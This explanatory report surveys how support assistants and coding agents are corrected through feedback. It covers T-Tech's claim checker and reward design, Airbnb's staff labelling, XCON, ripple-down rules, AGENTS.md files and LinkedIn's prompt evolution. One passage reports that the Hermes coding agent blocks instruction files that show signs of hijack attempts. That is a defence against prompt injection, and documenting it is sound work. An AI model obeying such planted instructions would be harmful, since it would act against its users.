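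Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the password example, the reset action is "hidden" from Analysts in the final note but "greyed out" in one of the added phrases. These descriptions conflict, and neither appears in the user's comment as quoted. The details may have come from another document, or from the researchers' editing of the example to protect the customer, but nobody could confirm them from the complaint alone.

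A note that was correct when written can also become entrenched when the product changes. Suppose version 9 of the portal lets Analysts reset passwords. Hazoom and colleagues argue that a note limited to version 8.2 would be irrelevant to questions outside its scope. This works for users who mention their version, but the user in the example didn't, and only one of the note's five added phrases mentions it. The old note could still outrank the new official article, because the system had tuned it to outrank articles on the same subject. Having someone check the affected notes at each release would reduce this risk.

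#### Approval and provenance

The main protection against a wrong correction is that, by default, a note stays unpublished until an administrator or knowledge owner at the customer approves it. Customers can switch to automatic publication, but this removes the only step that requires someone who knows the product to judge whether the note is true. The people who complain are often support engineers and product specialists, so their corrections are probably better than the general public's, but even specialists can misremember a rule or know only an outdated version.

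Approval works best if the approver sees the final wording beside the original comment. The notes make this possible because each one records the feedback event, the question that triggered it, the corrected answer, the time, the customer and the designated owner. Someone who doubted an answer about passwords could follow its citation to the note, and from there to the user's comment. This trail is much clearer than the one provided by the published description of Vigil.

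The records that Hazoom and colleagues list don't include the name of the person who approved the note, the evidence they relied on, or the drafts between the first and last versions. If "greyed out" turned out to be wrong, an investigator would also need those drafts to tell whether the phrase came from the user, a competing document or the model that rewrote the note.

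## T-Tech and Airbnb: checking human replies before learning from them

Mosaic AI writes a correction only after a complaint. The replies that support staff write every day are a much larger source of possible corrections. ByteDance's Vigil stores these replies automatically, whereas T-Tech, the T-Technology Group of the Russian bank T-Bank, checks them first. T-Tech's assistant answers questions about referral programmes, which give customers bonuses for inviting friends. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of the factual claims in staff replies lacked full support in anything the assistant could read. Few of these claims were wrong, and staff errors affected at most about 5% of the examples the team inspected by hand.

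### Why a correct reply can mislead an assistant

An employee might look up a customer's account and write, "Your bonus will arrive on Friday." That is true for this customer, but an assistant that learns from the reply may give other customers the same date without having seen their records.

Researchers call this the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with a player who starts in the middle of a line and must reach a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end that is, but the student sees only the nearest squares. Half of the teacher's examples go left and half go right, so a student who copies them steps left or right at random. The student would do better to walk to one end and look, but the teacher never needs to look, so its examples never show this. A support reply has the same defect as the teacher's examples, because it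 contains the answer without the lookup behind it.

Staff also do things that an assistant can't. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) trained an assistant for Purdue University's research computing centre on resolved support tickets. Many replies recorded an action, such as "I've added you to the standby queue", and an assistant that copied them would falsely claim to have granted access. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite these replies as advice on how to request the change. They then removed 632 question-and-answer pairs (4.7%) that still seemed to claim an action or report a temporary condition such as an outage. They also left out 19,714 older tickets because many concerned retired hardware.

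*AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) prompts a language model to extract "factually correct high-quality knowledge" from a call transcript and to skip time-sensitive answers. The second instruction should exclude the Friday promise, but a transcript can't show whether a general rule the employee stated is true, so the prompt isn't enough to keep false rules out of the knowledge base.

Even a direct correction from staff can mislead. In another T-Tech system, a model suggests the next step in a support case and an employee accepts or replaces it. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,370 suggestions that employees rejected over four days. It estimates from samples that 37.2% were acceptable, and that employees often rejected these because they wanted softer wording or an optional check. Only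 43.2% were clear model errors, and 6.9% involved things the model couldn't see or do, such as reading a customer's image. If a feedback loop treated every rejection as a reviewed failure, more than a third of its corrections would be for suggestions that were already acceptable.

### How Walker checks a reply

T-Tech's checking agent, Walker, is based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and works on past conversations. It splits each staff reply into single factual claims and questions, then searches the knowledge base and the customer records available to the assistant. It labels each item as supported, partially supported or not found, and notes where it found any support.

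In the main run, Walker checked 2,760 replies containing 8,680 factual claims. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had nothing unresolved, because a single unsupported claim leaves a reply unresolved. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random across replies of equal length, only about 40% of replies would have had none, so these claims seem to be concentrated in some replies, perhaps the longer ones. Checking each claim separately lets T-Tech keep the supported claims from the other 45% of replies.

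Only about 580 of the roughly 2,190 claims without full support called for a new article, because they pointed to a general rule or instruction missing from the knowledge base. About 1,130 concerned missing, incomplete or ambiguous customer records, and about 480 concerned service procedures, such as whether the company could reconsider a decision. Writing an article for every one of these claims would have filled the knowledge base with facts about individual customers.

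The team tuned Walker to miss as few gaps as possible, so it also raises many false alarms. On 100 test examples it caught 90% of the gaps, but about a third of its flags were wrong. If those rates held in the main run, the real share of claims with a gap would be closer to 19% than 25%.

### From a gap to a new rule

Walker's findings go into a report that groups claims with the same missing information, counts the conversations affected and shows five examples. A content editor who knows the subject then looks for the answer. If it is already in the knowledge base, the editor points to the passage Walker missed. If it is in another company document, the editor adds that document. If nobody has written it down, the editor asks the team responsible for the rule and records the answer.

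In one case, Walker found no source for a claim that a status would update within 96 hours. The editor added a sentence saying that the status updates within 96 hours after the customer completes all the promotion's requirements, and noted that the missing rule concerned the status, not the payment of the reward. An assistant could easily misread the new sentence and promise the reward itself within 96 hours. Stoianov and colleagues give this mistake as an example of how their trained assistant can still go wrong.

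The main safeguard against entrenchment is that an editor consults the responsible team. Without that check, the only evidence for a new rule would be that an employee once stated it. The knowledge base also has a source map that shows what each document covers and which source takes precedence. The researchers don't publish the precedence rules, but they say that evidence found only in unverified sources needs confirmation.

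Neither safeguard catches an error that appears in both employees' replies and the documents. If an article still contained an outdated 90-day refund rule and an employee repeated it, Walker would label the claim as supported, and no editor would look at it.

Editors change the documents, while developers extend the assistant's access to records and revise its prompt. Walker then checks fresh conversations. The team stops when another run brings no new insights. It doesn't aim for full support, which is sensible because some records remain restricted to staff. In this case, reading the report took about a day, editing about five days and building the tools about a week.

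The knowledge base grew from about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 47,000 over four stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Replies checked | Claims and questions with full support | Replies with nothing unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 34,100 | 200 | 60.0% | 46.0% |
| Expanded sample | 43,600 | 1,230 | 64.9% | 43.8% |
| Draft | 48,300 | 1,090 | 62.8% | 30.3% |
| Revised | 46,900 | 2,760 | 75.9% | 54.8% |

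The draft had the most text and the lowest share of clean replies, so adding text didn't guarantee better coverage. The table doesn't show a simple trend, though, because the team changed Walker's instructions along the way. Early versions ignored staff's clarifying questions, and later versions checked whether those questions were justified.

For each gap, the report keeps every conversation that revealed it, so an editor can see what prompted a change. Stoianov and colleagues don't describe a permanent link from the new sentence to those conversations, or a record of who confirmed the rule.

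### Training on the verified claims

T-Tech also used the verified claims to train its assistant, based on the model Qwen3.6-27B, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same past conversation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The core of the final score is

p(0.3 + 0.7c),

where p measures how well the evidence the assistant retrieved supports its facts, and c measures how fully the answer covers the verified staff claims. A fully supported answer that covers none of those claims scores 0.3, while an answer that covers all of them with only half its facts supported scores 0.5. Other terms reward searching the knowledge base and penalise broken rules, missed requests and excessive length.

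Earlier experiments with simpler scores show how much checking the human replies helped. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged answers that contained unsupported or distorted facts or broke a response rule, and judged whether each answer addressed the customer's request.

| What the training rewarded | Answers flagged | Requests addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Covering all staff claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Covering only verified staff claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
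| Supported facts, and covering all staff claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Supported facts, and covering only verified staff claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Removing unverified claims cut the flagged share by about six points each time, but also lowered the share of requests addressed by three or four points. Checking the assistant's own facts cut the flagged share by more than 40 points. Filtering human replies therefore helps, but it can't replace checks on what the assistant writes.

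T-Tech also tried the simpler method of deleting the unsupported claims and training a model to copy what was left. That model addressed only 55.2% of requests, compared with 80.4% for a model that copied GPT-5.5's work. The researchers suggest that the deleted claims may have contained information essential to the answer. Purdue's method of replacing a staff action with advice on how to request it may lose less information.

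#### Turning reviewers' comments into training checks

Support-quality assessors also reviewed 674 of the assistant's answers and described the problems they saw. The team grouped these comments, dropped matters of taste such as how to greet a customer, and wrote 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring errors. One recurring error was confusing the customer who sent the invitation with the friend who received it.

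Training used ten of the checks. Each had to flag more than 5% of the assistant's answers, and flag them clearly more often than staff replies to the same conversations. The checks had weights from 0.1 to 0.5, with the highest for those that detected broken mandatory rules or disclosure of restricted information.

The experiment replaced a general score for following the rules with these checks and a penalty for missing the customer's request. The flagged share fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of requests addressed rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the individual checks.

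Comparing the assistant with staff is a reasonable way to discard checks that penalise normal practice. But an error that staff make as often as the assistant then never becomes a training check, however serious it is.

### What happened with customers

T-Tech first compared several versions in a nine-day randomized trial with 19,118 customers. One version had learned to follow templates of good staff replies, including their structure, detail and tone. In offline comparisons, a judge preferred its answers to those of the eventual winner 74.2% of the time, excluding ties. In the trial, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the winner. It also reduced staff time per customer by less (11.0% vs. 28.6%), and reviewers found critical errors in more of its conversations (2.8% vs. 0.9%).

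Sounding like a good employee was therefore a poor guide to usefulness. There were some signs of this in the offline tests, where the judge that checked for unsupported facts and broken rules flagged 23.5% of the template version's answers and only 8.6% of the winner's.

T-Tech then tested the winner against its existing scripted bot in an eight-day randomized test, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The winner closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the scripted bot. Closing a conversation doesn't prove that the problem was solved, but repeat contact within 48 hours was also lower, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%. Average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, assessors found critical errors in 0.7%, well below the company's limit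 of 5%.

These are strong results for the whole system, but they can't isolate the effect of the knowledge-base revisions, because the new assistant also differed from the old bot in its model, training and tools. The researchers could limit how much of the gain came from one new tool, which finds missing applications. The assistant used it in 2.0% of conversations, so it can directly explain at most two points of the 17.5-point gain. No similar limit exists for the documents. To measure their effect, T-Tech would have to run the same trained assistant with the original knowledge base for some customers and the revised one for others.

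The trial also does not show how well the revised text works over time. Monitoring continued for about five weeks after launch, and assessors recorded errors of any severity in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations. The figure in the earlier test was 9.3%, but the mix of conversations may have differed.

### Airbnb: asking staff what was missing

Walker has to work out afterwards what an employee knew. Airbnb asks the employee during the case. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe an assistant that drafts two replies for a member of the support staff, who then gives four kinds of feedback:

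- which draft is better;
- whether she will use it, and why;
- whether the documents behind it were relevant;
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice she relied on.

In the pilot, 40 employees labelled more than 5,000 cases from customers in the United States. Each labelled about 11 cases a day, so the total amounts to little more than two working weeks of labelling. They worked in a messaging channel where replies were due within hours, which gave them more time than they would have in a live chat.

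A person and a language model then checked whether the labels matched what the employee told the customer. For example, if the employee quoted a refund amount without listing its source, they counted the label as incomplete. This check catches careless labelling, but an employee who relied on an old refund rule would still pass if the labels matched the reply.

Retraining on the labels improved both search and answers. The share of relevant documents among the top 75 results rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, compared with 67.0% after training on labels collected offline. A score for factual accuracy and policy compliance rose from 0.851 to 0.882, and staff used the drafts 4.5% more often. Updates took weeks instead of three months.

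None of these figures measures the effect of the missing-knowledge flags alone, because the offline labels didn't include that category and the new models learned from several kinds of feedback together. The flags go into training data, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe a step where an editor writes or approves a missing article.

#### Why missing knowledge can't wait

Airbnb also used about 2,000 cases to test when staff should label them. For missing knowledge, agreement between the labels and the reply was 76.5% when staff labelled during the case and 63.9% when they labelled afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to the other three labels. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately if the deadline allows, and adding the other three labels after the reply.

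A likely reason is that the other questions concern text still on the screen, while this one requires the employee to remember what she looked up or already knew. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the agreement score averages two reviewers, and immediate labelling raised the language model's score by 18.5 points but the human reviewers' score by only 6.5.

### What each method asks of people

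| | T-Tech | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the gap | Walker, from past replies | The employee handling the case |
| Extra work for support staff | None during the conversation | Four kinds of feedback on each labelled case |
| How people check the result | Editors look for a source or ask the team responsible | Reviewers compare labels with the reply |
| Where the result goes | Documents, tools, prompt and training | Training for search, ranking and answers |

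At T-Tech, a few specialists do the work. They spent about six days on the report and the edits. This suits a narrow subject with only twelve files, but a company with thousands of policies would need many more editors. Airbnb spreads the work across its support staff. The median time for each label was one to two minutes, so adding all four labels to 11 cases a day would take about an hour. Using the mean times instead gives nearly three hours. That is hard to reconcile with the report that staff who labelled cases stayed about as productive as others, unless the longest times include interruptions. Zhao and colleagues warn of fatigue if the labelling continues.

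The two methods could work together. While the case is open, an employee could flag only missing knowledge, which took a median of 1.6 minutes, and an editor could confirm the rule before it entered the knowledge base. Walker would still help find gaps that nobody flagged.

Both methods need people who still answer customers, and successful automation reduces their number. Analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) say that Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a human in the latest quarter, up from 33% in the previous one. At T-Tech, the weekly average after launch was between 84% and 88% of conversations. The remaining staff replies will mostly concern unusual or difficult cases, so they will provide little evidence of whether the articles on routine questions are still correct. A company could keep some of that evidence by sending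 a small random sample of routine questions to staff and comparing their replies with the assistant's.

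## Rules added one failure at a time: expert systems and coding agents

T-Tech's editors write sentences that a language model interprets. In the 1980s, companies ran a stricter version of this loop with expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge as IF–THEN rules. When the program made a mistake, someone added or changed a rule. Papers on two of these systems describe how years of these repairs affected the rules. The companies' experience is useful again because some software developers now add a line to an instruction file when an AI coding agent gets something wrong.

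### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were unique. Its XCON program, originally named R1, checked each order, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. One rule made XCON check for panel space before it installed a certain kind of terminal interface.

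The early rule counts below come from *The Formative Years* (1981) by John McDermott, who built the first version at Carnegie-Mellon University. The later ones come from *R1 And Beyond* (1984) by Stephen Polit of Digital, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott had built a prototype for simple orders |
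| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its mistakes on harder orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's team had rewritten it |
| December 1980 | 850 | The developers had added new abilities and fixed reported problems |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff had taken over |
| 1984 | 2,500 | XCON handled all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital was writing a successor |

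The program grew in the summer of 1979 through reviewed failures. McDermott ran orders through it and showed the results to experts. When an expert found a mistake, they discussed it, and McDermott wrote one rule to correct it and several more for related situations the expert had mentioned. He had guessed that the prototype contained about half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had three times as many rules. The special situations had therefore taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

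Digital then had six experts check XCON's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and the company put the program into regular use in January 1980. But the program still lacked much of the knowledge it needed, and from May to December factory staff filed a problem report on about 40% of orders.

An engineer sorted these reports by cause, and they fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an order entered incorrectly, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. So only about two in five reports required a change to the rules, and one in five described no fault. Fixing the gaps took about 100 new rules. Another 250 gave XCON new abilities, such as planning how the cabinets would fit in a customer's room.

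A factory manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which its developers had designed it to do. His staff built what they could from an incomplete order while someone asked the customer about the rest, so they needed a diagram without the added parts. The developers then had XCON process incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts added and once without. If they had just stopped it from adding parts, they would have removed one of the main reasons for building the program.

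#### What happened to the rules

The rewrite in early 1980 shows how untidy the rules had become after little more than a year. It took McDermott's team about four person-months, longer than he had expected. They dropped about 150 rules because a new programming language and a better understanding of the task made them unnecessary. They eliminated another 150 by removing repetition, merging narrow rules into general ones, and simplifying the program's approach. The new version needed about 50 additional rules, partly because it could do more.

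McDermott concluded that a program like XCON has to grow piece by piece, because experts recognise what is missing only when they see a mistake. But he thought this growth would probably make the knowledge "convoluted" and harder for maintainers to understand, and he expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, which is about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new language, RIME, for its successor. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) called the upkeep a "nightmare" and traced much of the difficulty with large rule bases to rules whose purpose nobody had clearly specified.

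Maintaining XCON also took specialists, and new ones needed about three months to become proficient in its language. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital kept releasing new components, each of which could require new rules, so not all of this work was due to failures. An airline that changes its fares every month would likewise have to keep updating its assistant's knowledge base, even if the assistant never made a mistake.

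### Ripple-down rules

Another method grew out of similar trouble with GARVAN-ES1, a medical system in Sydney that added comments to reports of thyroid hormone tests. It was 96% accurate when it came into use in 1984. After about two years of maintenance, it was 99.7% accurate and had doubled in size, according to *A formal framework to build domain knowledge ontologies for ripple-down rules-based systems*, by Martínez-Béjar, Benjamins and colleagues. Doubling the system therefore improved the result for fewer than four reports in a hundred.

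During this work, Paul Compton and R. Jansen noticed that experts asked for a general account of their reasoning tended to justify one conclusion in one context, but could easily name the difference between two cases. Compton and Jansen built a method called ripple-down rules on this observation. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains the method in detail.

The program starts with a default rule that always applies. Each rule can lead to further rules through an "except" branch, which the program follows if the rule applies, and an "if not" branch, which it follows if it doesn't. The last rule that applied provides the answer.

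When an expert rejects an answer, the program compares the new case with the case stored with the rule that gave that answer, and lists the features that only one of them has. The expert gives the right answer and chooses at least one of these differences as the condition for a new rule. The program adds the new rule at the end of the path it has just followed and stores the new case with that rule. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

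Compton and Jansen call the stored examples "cornerstone cases". After every change, the program checks that each one still gets the right answer, so they work as regression tests that accumulate as people correct mistakes.

#### Three corrections to a refund policy

Suppose an airline builds its refund rules this way, and that rule 0, which applies to everyone, gives the answer "no refund".

| Passenger | Wrong answer | New rule | Where the rule goes | Earlier cases protected |
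|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled Ana's flight | No refund, from rule 0 | Rule 1: if the airline cancelled the flight, give a refund | "Except" branch of rule 0 | None yet |
| The airline cancelled Ben's flight, and he accepted a seat on a later one | Refund, from rule 1 | Rule 2: if the passenger accepted another flight, give no refund | "Except" branch of rule 1 | Ana |
| Chloe's flight was on schedule, but her father died before departure | No refund, from rule 0 | Rule 3: if a close relative died before departure, give a refund | "If not" branch of rule 1 | Ana and Ben |

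For the second correction, the program compares Ben's case with Ana's. The airline cancelled both flights, so the expert has to name something that differs between the cases. She points out that Ben accepted a later flight. Ana hadn't accepted one, so rule 2 can't change her answer. Rule 3, the third correction, can't change either answer, because the program tests it only when the airline hasn't cancelled the flight.

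This protects the stored cases but not every passenger who used to get the right answer. Suppose Ella accepted a later flight and the airline cancelled that one too. Before the second correction she would have received a refund under rule 1, but rule 2 now denies it. No stored case would reveal the problem, because no case like Ella's had needed a correction.

The method also doesn't verify that the expert chose the right difference. If Ben had paid by credit card and Ana in cash, a rule that refused refunds to credit-card customers would pass every check. And if the airline changed its policy on cancelled flights, the check would still require Ana's old answer until someone updated her case.

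#### Repeated rules in different branches

The structure that protects Ana and Ben also causes the method's best-known weakness, which is that the expert may have to write the same rule more than once. Suppose the airline cancels Dev's flight, he accepts a later one, and his mother dies before it leaves. The program applies rule 1 and then rule 2, and refuses a refund. It never tests the bereavement rule, which is on a branch for passengers whose flights went ahead. The expert has to write that rule again as an exception to rule 2.

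The airline then has two copies of one policy, and a later correction may reach only one of them.

Richards describes a later version, multiple classification ripple-down rules, that reduces the repetition. The program follows every branch whose rule applies and can give several answers. The airline could put the bereavement rule directly under rule 0, so the program would test it for every passenger. Dev would then get two answers, "refund" and "no refund", and the expert would see the conflict, though she would still have to resolve it. In Richards's example of classifying animals, adding each animal's type to a finished set of rules brought the total to ten rules in the original version and eight in the later one. But when the builder planned from the start to name both the animal and its type, the original needed five rules and the later version six.

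Martínez-Béjar and colleagues, including Compton, point out another drawback. The rules contain no overall model of the subject, so two experts can use different terms for the same thing, or make different assumptions, without either noticing.

#### PEIRS and its successors

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a pathologist in training built about 2,000 rules, only 200 of them before the system went live. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. A pathologist checked the comments, which provided a steady supply of reviewed failures.

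Unlike XCON, PEIRS didn't need programmers to maintain it. Compton notes on *Paul Compton's home page* that the original version of the method limited PEIRS, since a report on several tests may need several comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because a new hospital information system couldn't send it cases or receive its comments, not because of this limitation.

Members of the PEIRS group later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the later version to laboratories. Its largest rule set has about 16,000 rules, and a pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add one. One laboratory's set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. The staff spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. Unlike at Digital, the work didn't increase as the number of rules grew.

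These results come from people with a stake in the method, and Compton owns a small share of the company. Time spent adding rules is a poor measure of accuracy. More than 80% of the patient-specific reports from the company's customers go out without a person checking them, and a mistake in one leads to a new rule only if somebody notices it later. Nobody compares the two methods on the same task either, and commenting on a test result is probably easier to divide into separate cases than fitting 90 components into a cabinet, where each choice limits the next.

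Ripple-down rules record provenance better than most of the loops in earlier sections. An engineer can trace an answer to the rules that produced it, and each rule to the case that prompted it. The case shows why the rule exists, information that Yen and colleagues found missing from large rule bases. A full record would still need the expert's name and the date.

### Instruction files for coding agents

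A coding agent is an AI system that reads, changes and runs code. Many software projects give it a text file of instructions, usually AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The file might name the command that runs the tests or forbid changes to a folder. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. More than 60,000 open-source projects had such a file by early 2026.

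Some developers use the file to record mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes its author's own file as a "failure-mode ledger", a running list of ways the agent has gone wrong. It also reports lapses in upkeep. In one code-review tool, the number of rules differed from the number stated at the top of the file, and a guide to a library of skills gave three inconsistent counts. One developer's experience can't show how common the practice is, but it shows that such files can develop the problems of an expert system at a much smaller size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends maintaining them like configuration, the settings that control a program, and measuring their effects.

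Coding agents apply the lines in an instruction file much less predictably than XCON applied its rules. When two of XCON's rules applied, the program preferred the one that matched more details of the situation. If two lines in AGENTS.md conflict, the model decides which to follow and may decide differently next time. The file also has no built-in place to record the case that prompted each line. Version control, which records changes to a project's files, can show who added a line and when, but it shows why only if that person wrote down the reason.

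#### Which file the agent reads

A correction may also never reach the agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they load instruction files in different ways. Hermes and OpenCode look for several file names in order and use the first they find. If a project has both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, a developer who adds a correction only to CLAUDE.md may see no effect in these agents. Hermes also scans each file for signs of an attempt to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it blocks the whole file, including any corrections in it.

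Several agents let a folder have its own AGENTS.md, which works better for large projects. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load that file only when the agent reads something in the folder, so a rule about payments takes up no space while the agent is working on the search page. This is a little like a ripple-down exception, which the program tests only in the context where it arose. However, the agent doesn't compare the new rule with an earlier case, so the rule can undo an older correction.

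#### Do the files help?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete real programming tasks. The researchers collected 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, which averaged 641 words. Each agent attempted every task with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file. Automated tests checked the results. The researchers also tried model-generated files on 300 tasks from the established SWE-bench collection.

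The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 on SWE-bench, and neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Both kinds increased the average cost per task:

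| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. This extra work cost money without producing clearly better results. Project overviews, which developers of coding agents recommend including, didn't help the agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

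Other evidence on time and token use is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of OpenAI's Codex agents that found savings in both, but criticises the study for not controlling for how the instructions reached the agent.

The developers' lines may still have been useful. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their tests to accept any solution that did what the task asked, so a rule such as "don't add new dependencies" could prevent a real annoyance without changing the score. They also had a model rewrite each task with precise specifications, which may have supplied information that an agent would otherwise have needed from the file. And they tested whole files, so nobody knows whether the lines that developers added after mistakes were more useful than the rest. An experiment could test this by removing only those lines and counting how often the old mistakes came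 back.

#### How many instructions can a model follow?

Each new line also takes some of the model's attention away from the others. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on long instructions for agents, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. Models generally did worse as the instructions got longer or included more requirements, and they rarely followed very long instructions perfectly. The paper suggests splitting the work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions.

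Some of this decline would happen even if the instructions didn't interfere with one another. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability p, and the chances are independent, it follows all of them with probability

pⁿ.

A model that follows each instruction 99% of the time would follow all of 50 instructions about 61% of the time, and all of 100 about 37% of the time. Real instructions vary in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on six code-style rules, one at a time. The model always included a licence notice, but kept to the line-length limit only 86.8% of the time and the variable-name limit 79.4%. Multiplying the six rates gives a 68% chance of following all the rules at once, not counting any difficulty from combining them.

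GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably do better on each rule. The agents in the 2026 experiment generally followed files of several hundred words, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of file length on success, so a short file probably isn't overloading a current agent. But Gloaguen and colleagues measured compliance mainly through the agents' choice of tools, which is easier to get right than fifty separate conventions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes the limit as a matter of phase transitions, which would mean that compliance drops abruptly at some point. A team that added one line a week might then see no harm until the file was too long.

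### Does every failure deserve a rule?

McDermott's experience supports writing many rules. Experts couldn't list the special situations in advance, and each mistake brought out knowledge they hadn't thought to mention. If a developer corrects an agent and writes nothing down, the next session may repeat the mistake.

But XCON's reports are good evidence against giving every failure a rule. Three in five of them concerned something other than the rules, and a new rule for a mistyped order would have made the program worse at handling correct ones. Coding agents add another difficulty because a model can fail once by chance, as Fang and colleagues found when they reran failed questions. A developer could rerun the task a few times before writing a rule, which takes little work compared with having the agent read another line in every later session.

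The extra cost of running the agent is a weaker objection. A rule pays for itself if

f · s · L > c,

where f is how often the mistake would occur per task, s is the share of those mistakes that the rule prevents, L is the cost of repairing one, and c is what the rule adds to the cost of each task. With Sonnet 4.5, a whole file of developers' instructions added 15 cents to a task. If the file prevented a single $30 repair in every 200 tasks, it would break even. Most teams would gladly pay that for a file that worked. The more serious costs are the ones the formula leaves out, such as crowding out other instructions or contradicting them.

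For some mistakes, an automated test works better than an instruction. If the agent keeps breaking the date format in invoices, a developer can add a test that fails whenever the format is wrong. The test works even if the agent overlooks the instruction, and it also catches the mistake when a human programmer makes it. Like a cornerstone case, it protects the correction against later changes. A test can't replace an instruction about something that no program can check, such as whether an error message sounds rude.

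The best argument for instruction files is that some of them contain facts the agent can't discover for itself. A project may look as if it would work with any package manager when the team's servers accept only one. Nor can an agent tell from the code that a customer still depends on an ugly old function, or that a folder belongs to another team. The result for uv is a small example, since the agents almost never chose it unless the file mentioned it. Gloaguen and colleagues accept this use and advise developers to include only requirements that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't cover, such as unusual conventions, and to test the file before adopting it.

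After a failure, a developer can therefore ask whether the agent could have found the answer in the project. If so, it may be better to make the answer easier to find or to add a test. If not, a line in the file is probably worth its space. Teams often learn from such a mistake that the fact was never written down.

Such a line still needs maintenance. If the team stops using uv, agents that follow the file will keep using it, perhaps more reliably than people would. Someone then has to remove the line, as OpenAI's staff do with outdated guidance in the Model Spec, or let a machine rewrite the file, as LinkedIn does with its assistant's instructions.

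## LinkedIn and Agentic Context Engineering: instructions rewritten by machine

LinkedIn uses a program to rewrite its support assistant's system prompt. The program generates many versions, tests them on stored cases and keeps the ones that score best. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that revising a prompt by hand could take weeks for a single line of business, while the products, help articles and underlying models kept changing. The program can revise prompts every week, but then nobody has to think about why a particular sentence is in the prompt.

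### How LinkedIn breeds a prompt

The method borrows from biological evolution:

1. A language model writes a first group of prompts, guided by the company's business rules.
2. The program runs every prompt on the stored cases and scores the results.
3. The highest-scoring prompts survive unchanged, and the program drops the rest.
4. A model blends pairs of survivors into new prompts and then alters each one.
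5. The program scores the new group and repeats the process for a set number of generations.

The team keeps the assistant's model and a dated snapshot of its documents fixed during each round. If someone revised the help articles halfway through, the team couldn't tell whether a better score came from the new prompt or the new articles.

Prompts that break a business rule score zero or are removed before selection, so higher accuracy can't make up for a broken rule.

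The snapshots also help with outdated text. Each refresh limits the search to the latest snapshot without deleting the earlier ones. If LinkedIn retired a refund rule, the assistant would stop finding it, but an engineer investigating an old answer could still see what the assistant had been able to read.

#### Release and rollback

A new prompt must pass tests on stored cases before it goes live, and it then handles a small part of the traffic before it handles the rest. LinkedIn first tries new ways of working in new services with few users. If a safeguard fails, the system rolls back to the previous version. Rollback is quick because prompts are configuration files, which engineers can change without releasing new software.

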